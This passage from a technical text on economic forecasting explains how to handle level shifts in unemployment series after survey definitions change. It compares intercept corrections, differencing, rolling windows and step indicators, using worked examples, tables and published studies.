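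Forecasters can carry this uncertainty forward by drawing several hundred values of δ from its estimated distribution, then rebuilding the series and refitting the model with each one. They should do this with both formulas, because no variance calculation includes the error from choosing the wrong formula. When the old rate is 12%, that choice changes the result by a full percentage point.

Van den Brakel and colleagues tested a correction on a Dutch survey of satisfaction with the police. In 2005 the old survey put satisfaction at 61.8% and the new one at 52.4%. They applied that gap to the old survey's 2006 result, using the formula for fractions, and predicted 54.2% for the new survey, which showed 55.1%. The difference is well within sampling error, but the test covers only one year, and satisfaction hardly changed in that year. They also cite a study of British public spending in which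 an exact recalculation differed substantially from a linked series.

Statisticians also revise rebuilt series. Istat's *Employment and unemployment* (2022) warns that users can compare figures only within the current reconstruction, because the final version also includes new population estimates. A forecaster should therefore download the whole series again instead of adding the latest month to an old file.

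### When there is no bridge

Sometimes forecasters have no records they can recode, no parallel run and no reliable control series. In Nigeria, for example, the last old survey and the first new one were two years apart, with a pandemic in between. In such cases, forecasters can start again with the new data, keep two separate series, or use a harmonised international one.

Starting the series again at the break avoids any error from linking but leaves very little data. If persistence is 0.9 and monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the average of two years of data has a standard error of 0.33 points, compared with 0.18 after ten years. Short samples also make persistence look too low. After two years the typical estimate would be about 0.75, so the model would predict that half of a shock fades in a little over two months, when it takes more than six.

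Keeping two series preserves the old data for studying past recessions or seasonal patterns. Eurostat still publishes its old quarterly and annual tables, with an "h" for "historical" in their codes. But the old series has ended, so nobody can check new forecasts of it. Sometimes a user can pay to continue the old survey. When the new Dutch survey showed satisfaction with the police more than nine points lower, the interior ministry continued the old one for another year.

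A harmonised series applies one definition to many countries and years. The ILO's modelled annual estimates are one example, but they are of little use for forecasting next month's figure. Where a country has no comparable survey, the values come from the ILO's model. A forecaster who fits a model to those years is therefore partly estimating the ILO's assumptions, and still has to convert the forecast to the national office's definition.

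## Forecasting after the definition has changed

A forecaster who already has an estimate of the level shift δ, from a parallel run or a model, can adjust the data for it and keep using the old figures. Without such an estimate, the main options are to correct the forecasts by their recent errors, to forecast changes instead of levels, or to fit the model to a shorter stretch of data. The earlier example (average 8%, ρ = 0.9, δ = −2, economy at its average) helps compare them. After the change the published rate stays at 6%, so the ideal forecast is 6% at every horizon.

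### When the size of the shift is known

The simplest method is to subtract 2 points from every old figure and fit the usual model to the result. The average becomes 6%, persistence stays at 0.9, and the forecasts are right on average.

Alternatively, the forecaster can leave the published figures alone and fit a step in the level with autoregressive errors:

yₜ = μ + δSₜ + uₜ, where uₜ = ρuₜ₋₁ + εₜ

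The step moves the average at once, and persistence applies only to u, the deviation from the current average. From a forecast origin T after the change, the forecast for h months ahead is

μ + δ + ρʰ(y_T − μ − δ)

In the example this is 6% at every horizon. The step has to be in the level, because the effect of a step in an ordinary autoregression builds up over several periods, while a change of definition shifts the series all at once.

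The second method takes more work, but it can estimate δ, μ and ρ together, or combine a parallel run's estimate of δ with the new data. It also makes the uncertainty about δ easier to include in the forecast.

Forecasts made before the switch need the full shift of −2 points at every horizon after it, but the date of the switch may be uncertain. The British statistical office, for example, has postponed its new survey several times. Suppose the forecast for the target month is 8% without the switch and 6% with it, and there is a 60% chance that the new measure will be in use by then. The probability-weighted average of 6.8% minimises the expected squared error, but neither survey is likely to produce a figure near it. Publishing both forecasts is more useful.

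### Correcting by recent errors

An intercept correction adds a recent forecast error to the model's equation, usually in every future month. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, show that adding the latest error this way removes the bias after a one-off change in the equation's constant, if that error already reflects the change. A new definition adds δ to the equation in its first month and (1 − ρ)δ in every later month, so it behaves like a one-off change in the constant only from its second month.

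A forecaster who overlooks this can make the forecasts much worse. In the first month of the example, the model predicts 8% and the office publishes 6%, an error of −2 points. For the next month, the model predicts 8 + 0.9 × (6 − 8) = 6.2%. Adding the full error of −2 lowers this to 4.2%, although the expected value is 6%. The starting figure of 6% already contains the shift, so adding the full error counts most of it twice. If the forecaster adds −2 in every future month, the forecast for a year ahead is −6.9%.

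In the second month the error averages 6 − 6.2 = −0.2. Adding that to the next forecast of 6.2% gives 6%.

| Correction added each month | Forecast for next month (%) | Forecast for a year ahead (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| First month's full error, −2 | 4.2 | −6.9 |
| Second month's expected error, −0.2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| −0.2, halved each month | 6.0 | 7.3 |

The last row shows a correction that gradually shrinks, which Clements and Hendry also consider. This suits a disturbance that fades, but after a change of definition it lets the forecast return most of the way to the old average.

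The second month's error averages −0.2, but if monthly shocks have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, it will usually fall between −0.6 and +0.2. Adding that error to the equation every month therefore also adds its noise every month. The first month's error is a much better guide to δ, but the forecaster needs to multiply it by 1 − ρ before adding it to the equation. Here the correction is −2 × 0.1 = −0.2, which has the same effect as lowering the model's average by the full 2 points.

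The next table compares typical (root-mean-square) errors in the example, assuming that the forecaster knows the old average and persistence.

| Method | One month ahead (points) | Twelve months ahead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| One later month's error | 0.28 | 1.50 |
| Average of four later errors | 0.22 | 0.84 |
| Average of twelve later errors | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| First month's error × (1 − ρ) | 0.20 | 0.46 |
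| Random walk | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| True shift known | 0.20 | 0.44 |

Correcting forecasts using a single error from after the change is no better than leaving them uncorrected, even when the shift is 2 points. A random walk forecasts well without any estimate of δ.

Clements and Hendry found a similar trade-off in British data. They fitted a model of earnings, prices and unemployment to data up to the end of 1979 and used it to forecast 1980 to early 1993, when the long-run relationship between the three seemed to have changed. Three years ahead, the forecasts of hourly earnings were about 9% too high on average. Adding the latest error at every step cut this to 3%, but raised the standard deviation of the errors from 4% to 12%. Their reported figures imply that the typical error grew from 9.6% to 12.6%. Adding the average of the last four errors instead gave a typical error of 9.0%. One year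 ahead, both corrections helped, and the four-error average reduced the typical error from 5.2% to 3.2%.

### When an adjustment is worth making

Suppose d is an unbiased estimate of the shift, with standard error s. A forecaster who ignores the shift makes an error of δ in the level, which adds δ² to the mean squared error. A forecaster who adjusts by d makes an error of δ − d, whose square averages s². For forecasts from an origin after the change, both terms shrink by the same factor, (1 − ρʰ)². Adjusting is therefore better at every horizon if

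s < |δ|

and worse if s is larger. This explains the tie in the table. One later month's error implies an estimate of δ with a standard error of 0.2 / 0.1 = 2 points, exactly the size of the shift.

The forecaster can also adjust by only part of the estimate. Adjusting by wd, where w is between 0 and 1, adds (1 − w)²δ² + w²s² to the mean squared error, which is smallest when

w = δ² / (δ² + s²)

Since δ is unknown, a practical substitute is w = 1 − s²/d², or zero if that is negative. For the Norwegian break in unemployment (5,371 people, standard error 3,659), w is 0.54, so a forecaster could reasonably add about 2,900 even though the estimate is not significant. To be significant, an estimate must be about twice its standard error, which is a stricter condition than the one for a better forecast.

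Boot and Pick's *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?* (2019) develops a test of whether a break is large enough for modelling it to improve the forecast. In a large number of macroeconomic series, they find such breaks much less often than existing tests indicate. However, their forecaster may not know the date of the break and compares a model fitted to all the data with one fitted only to the data after it. Searching for the date and using a smaller sample both add noise to the forecast. A forecaster who knows the date of a documented redesign and has a separate estimate of δ avoids most of that noise, so correcting for a smaller shift can be worthwhile.

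The 1994 redesign of the American labour-force survey shows the risk of assuming that an estimate is unbiased. The parallel run suggested that the redesign raised the unemployment rate by about 0.5 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.12, so the rule clearly favoured adjusting. If the true effect was 0.08 points, as the later estimate suggests, adding 0.5 would have put forecasts out by 0.42 points, compared with only 0.08 if forecasters had ignored the redesign.

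When an estimate has a bias b, the forecaster should compare b² + s² with δ². Nobody knew b in 1993, but a cautious forecaster could have allowed for it. If the effect of fieldwork differences between the surveys plausibly had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the total standard error would be 0.32. The formula for w would then give an adjustment of 0.29 points and an error of 0.21, half as large. The figure of 0.3 is a guess, but leaving fieldwork out is also a guess, because it assumes the effect is zero.

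### Forecasting changes instead of levels

A model in differences predicts the change from the latest figure and has no fixed average to return to. Castle and colleagues (2024) keep the persistence estimated from the original model and use it to forecast the next change:

forecast for next month = y_T + ρ(y_T − y_T₋₁)

For a first-order autoregression, this is algebraically the same as adding the model's latest error at every step. It therefore has the same problem in the first month, when it gives 6 + 0.9 × (6 − 8) = 4.2%, but from the second month on it gives 6% on average. A random walk leaves out the second term and gives 6% immediately, so it is the safer choice in the month after a known change of definition.

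When nothing has changed, the ordinary model's one-month error is next month's shock, with variance σ². The differenced forecast also carries over the latest shock, so its error variance is 2σ². At longer horizons the variance more than doubles. In simulations with 45 observations, Castle and colleagues found that differencing made the one-month errors much smaller about half the time. But even a model with the correct breaks often stopped being the best forecaster once they differenced it.

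A forecaster can switch back to the ordinary model once they have enough new data to estimate the new average. In the example, that takes years unless the first month gives a clear estimate of δ.

### How much old data to keep

A rolling window drops the oldest month whenever a new one arrives. One year after the change in the example, a ten-year window gives a year-ahead forecast of about 6.65%, and a five-year window about 6.42%. Four years after the change, the five-year window gives 6.10%. (These figures use the large-sample formula for persistence in a refitted model, so they are approximate.)

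Using only the new data avoids the bias but makes the average and persistence hard to estimate. A compromise is to give the old data a smaller weight. Suppose the old average has a standard error of s₁ and the new one s₂. Ignoring the slight correlation between them, the best weight on the old average is

s₂² / (δ² + s₁² + s₂²)

With ten years of old data and two of new, s₁ is 0.18 and s₂ is 0.33. For a shift of 2 points, the old average should get a weight of only 3%. For a shift of 0.3 points it should get 47%, so discarding the old data would lose a lot of information. These weights apply only to the average. The old data may still be the best source for estimating persistence, which a pure level shift does not affect.

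*Selection of an estimation window in the presence of data revisions* (Hännikäinen, 2016) compares forecasting methods for the period just after a break, including rolling windows, weights that decline with age, and averages of forecasts from windows of different lengths. Using all the data, including data from before the break, often gave the most accurate forecasts. For US inflation after the break of the early 1980s, the other methods' errors were 7.5% to 52.9% larger. For output growth after the 2008 crisis, the differences were smaller.

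This is a reason not to shorten the window automatically, but it doesn't justify ignoring a known shift of 2 points. The simulations include breaks in persistence and volatility as well as in the constant, and the growth rates he forecasts are much less persistent than unemployment. When the size of the shift, δ, is known, the forecaster can adjust the old figures by that amount and keep the whole sample without the bias.

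### When persistence changes too

Step indicators can correct a changed average but not changed persistence. Castle and colleagues therefore add interacted step indicators, which multiply each step by the previous value of the series. With a single break, this gives the same regression as the Chow test:

yₜ = a + b yₜ₋₁ + c Sₜ + d Sₜyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

If c differs from zero and d does not, only the constant has changed. If d differs from zero, persistence changes from b to b + d at the break. This also changes the average unless c offsets the effect, because the average equals the constant divided by one minus the persistence.

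The method first searches for ordinary steps as usual. A second stage creates an interaction for each step found, then selects among the steps and interactions together, possibly at a looser significance level such as 1%. In the simulations, models with only ordinary steps forecast well after changes in the constant but were usually the worst choice after changes in persistence. Adding interactions generally gave reliable forecasts, with little loss of accuracy when only the constant had changed.

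In the model of British unemployment described earlier, the ordinary steps greatly improved the fit to the old data but lowered the typical forecast error only from 0.67 points to 0.65. Replacing the 1974 step with an interaction cut it to 0.40. For wages, adding indicators worsened the forecasts. The error was 1.89 points without indicators, 3.36 with steps, and 2.59 when the model also selected among interactions. A plain autoregression had a lower error than all three, at 1.68.

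An interaction would be useful if the new definition removed many long-term unemployed people and so lowered persistence, but it is hard to estimate soon after the change. With two years of new monthly data and a true persistence of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.09, so the forecaster could not reliably tell 0.9 from 0.8. A series rebuilt from individual records would show the difference much sooner.

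### How the methods compare on real series

Most of the evidence from real data concerns breaks in the economy. These can be gradual or temporary, and researchers often have to estimate their dates. A documented definition change is easier to correct, so this evidence is more useful for judging automatic methods than for deciding whether to use a measured δ.

*Forecasting Persistent Data with Possible Structural Breaks* (Enders and Prodan, 2008) comes closest to the subject. It compares forecasts of monthly unemployment rates in ten OECD countries, using older methods that ignore breaks, such as exponential smoothing, and newer ones that estimate them. No method was best in every case, but the older ones often did better. It probably helps that exponential smoothing adapts to a new level without needing a break date, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reason.

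*The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) covers 60 US series, 39 quarterly and 21 monthly. About three-quarters had at least one break. For 85% of the quarterly series, a model that allowed for breaks gave the best point forecasts one quarter ahead. The same was true for 67% of the monthly series one month ahead. The gains were small, usually under 5%, and not statistically significant on average.

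Scoring the whole predicted distribution, and not just its midpoint, reversed the ranking. Models without an explicit break process, especially those fitted to rolling windows, then did best in about 80% of the quarterly series and almost all the monthly ones. A forecaster who needs reliable intervals should therefore not choose a method by its average point error alone.

Correcting a known past bias can also fail. Croushore (2025) tested such corrections in *Improving Biased Forecasts in Real Time*, using professional forecasts of US corporate profits as a share of GDP. At each date he estimated the average error over the previous five or ten years and added it to the next forecast. When he estimated the bias from the latest data available at each date and scored the results against an early release, the corrections increased the typical error by more than 30%. Adding only half the estimated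 bias still increased the error by about 10%.

The bias changed too much over time for its past average to be a good guide to future bias. A level shift from a new definition lasts, so correcting for it should work better, but the size of the shift, δ, can also vary with the season and the business cycle. Croushore's result is a good reason not to correct for every run of errors in the same direction without knowing its cause.

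### Tests from 2026

Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) ran a test in *SynForecast* that more closely resembles a change of definition. They generated otherwise identical artificial monthly series with and without a sudden, lasting level shift. The shift was three times the typical standard deviation of the series, and the methods received no information about it. The table shows how much the shift increased each method's average error over the next 18 months, measured in units of a naive forecast's error.

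| Months from shift to forecast origin | Repeating last year's values | Exponential smoothing | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.62 | +1.44 | +1.90 |
| 6 | +1.14 | +0.15 | +1.39 |
| 18 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.33 |
| 36 | 0.00 | +0.07 | +0.01 |
| Error without a shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The neural network was the most accurate method when there was no shift, but the least accurate just after one. It used only the last 18 months of data as input, so it recovered once the figures from before the shift had left that window. Exponential smoothing regained most of its accuracy within six months. The researchers work for the company that develops the software, but favouring one product would not explain these results, which follow from how much past data each method uses.

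*4Cast Lab* (2026), a paper on a forecasting application, tests several methods on the US unemployment rate from 2010 to 2025. No method improved on a random walk by more than 1% one month ahead. An automatically chosen autoregressive model was 17% worse than the random walk at one month and 40% worse at twelve. Gradient boosting, a machine-learning method, beat the random walk by 19% at twelve months, but the procedure for choosing a model on earlier data had not selected it, and the gain was not significant after allowing for the ten models tried. The jump in unemployment in April 2020 dominates these errors. Because that jump was real and mostly temporary, the results show how hard the random walk is to beat but provide little evidence about lasting breaks.

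Two other tests use simulated data with breaks. In *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), choosing the window length from the data reduced the typical error by at least 28% compared with using the full sample, and lost almost no accuracy when there was no break. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) tests correcting an average of several forecasts using its past errors. In every scenario, the corrections did worse in the first 12 periods after a break than later. When persistence fell sharply, they increased the mean squared error after the break by 11% to 21%. Forecasters who rely on automatic corrections should therefore check them most carefully in the first year after a break.

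### Scoring forecasts across the change

A forecast of "the unemployment rate" can be right under one definition and wrong under another. Suppose someone had asked in 2021 whether Nigeria's rate would be below 10% at the end of 2022. The answer would be yes using the published rate of 5.3%, but no using the old 20-hour threshold, which gives about 12% when applied to the same survey.

The forecaster and anyone who will judge the forecast should agree on these points in advance:

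- the exact series, including whether it is seasonally adjusted;
- the definition and survey;
- the data vintage, meaning the edition of the data that counts, such as the first release or the figure on a fixed date;
- what happens if the office changes the definition before the target month or stops publishing the series.

A forecast's measured error can depend more on the vintage of data used to score it than on the quality of the forecast. Croushore scored the same profit forecasts against several vintages. The average error was 0.05 points against an early release, 0.20 against the last release before a major revision of methods, and 1.21 against the latest data. He argues for scoring forecasts against the last release before such a revision, because forecasters in 1971 could hardly have allowed for concepts that the statistical office introduced decades later.

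That works for months the office had already published under the old definition. For later months, an old-measure figure exists only if the office keeps the old survey going. Otherwise, the judge can estimate one by subtracting δ from the new figure. In the example, a forecast of 8% for the first new month has an error of −2 against the published 6%, but zero against the converted figure of 6 − (−2) = 8%. The error against the converted figure is a fairer test of the economic forecast, but the error against the published figure is fairer if the forecaster had promised to predict the headline number, so it is best to report both. The estimate of δ used for scoring should be made without using the forecasts, since a δ chosen to make the errors average zero would hide any real bias.

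The month of the change needs to be scored separately when forecast errors are averaged. A 2-point error in that month is 4 when squared, which adds as much to the total as 100 ordinary months with a typical error of 0.2 points. A ranking of forecasters that includes that month therefore mainly reflects who knew about the new definition.

Forecast intervals should widen to allow for uncertainty about δ. For a forecast origin before the change, the variance increases by s². For an origin after it, the variance increases by only (1 − ρʰ)²s², because the latest figure already includes the shift. If s is 0.5 points in the example, the 95% intervals are as follows.

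| Forecast | Ignoring uncertainty about δ | Made before the change | Made after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month ahead | ±0.39 | ±1.06 | ±0.40 |
| Twelve months ahead | ±0.86 | ±1.31 | ±1.11 |

These intervals treat the other parameters as known and δ as constant, so they are still somewhat too narrow. If the shift might vary over the business cycle, the forecaster can draw different values of δ for booms and recessions and simulate forecasts from each. s should also account for possible biases in the parallel run. In the American case, a 95% interval based only on sampling error would have run from about 0.26 to 0.74 around the estimate of 0.5, excluding the 0.08 that researchers later found.
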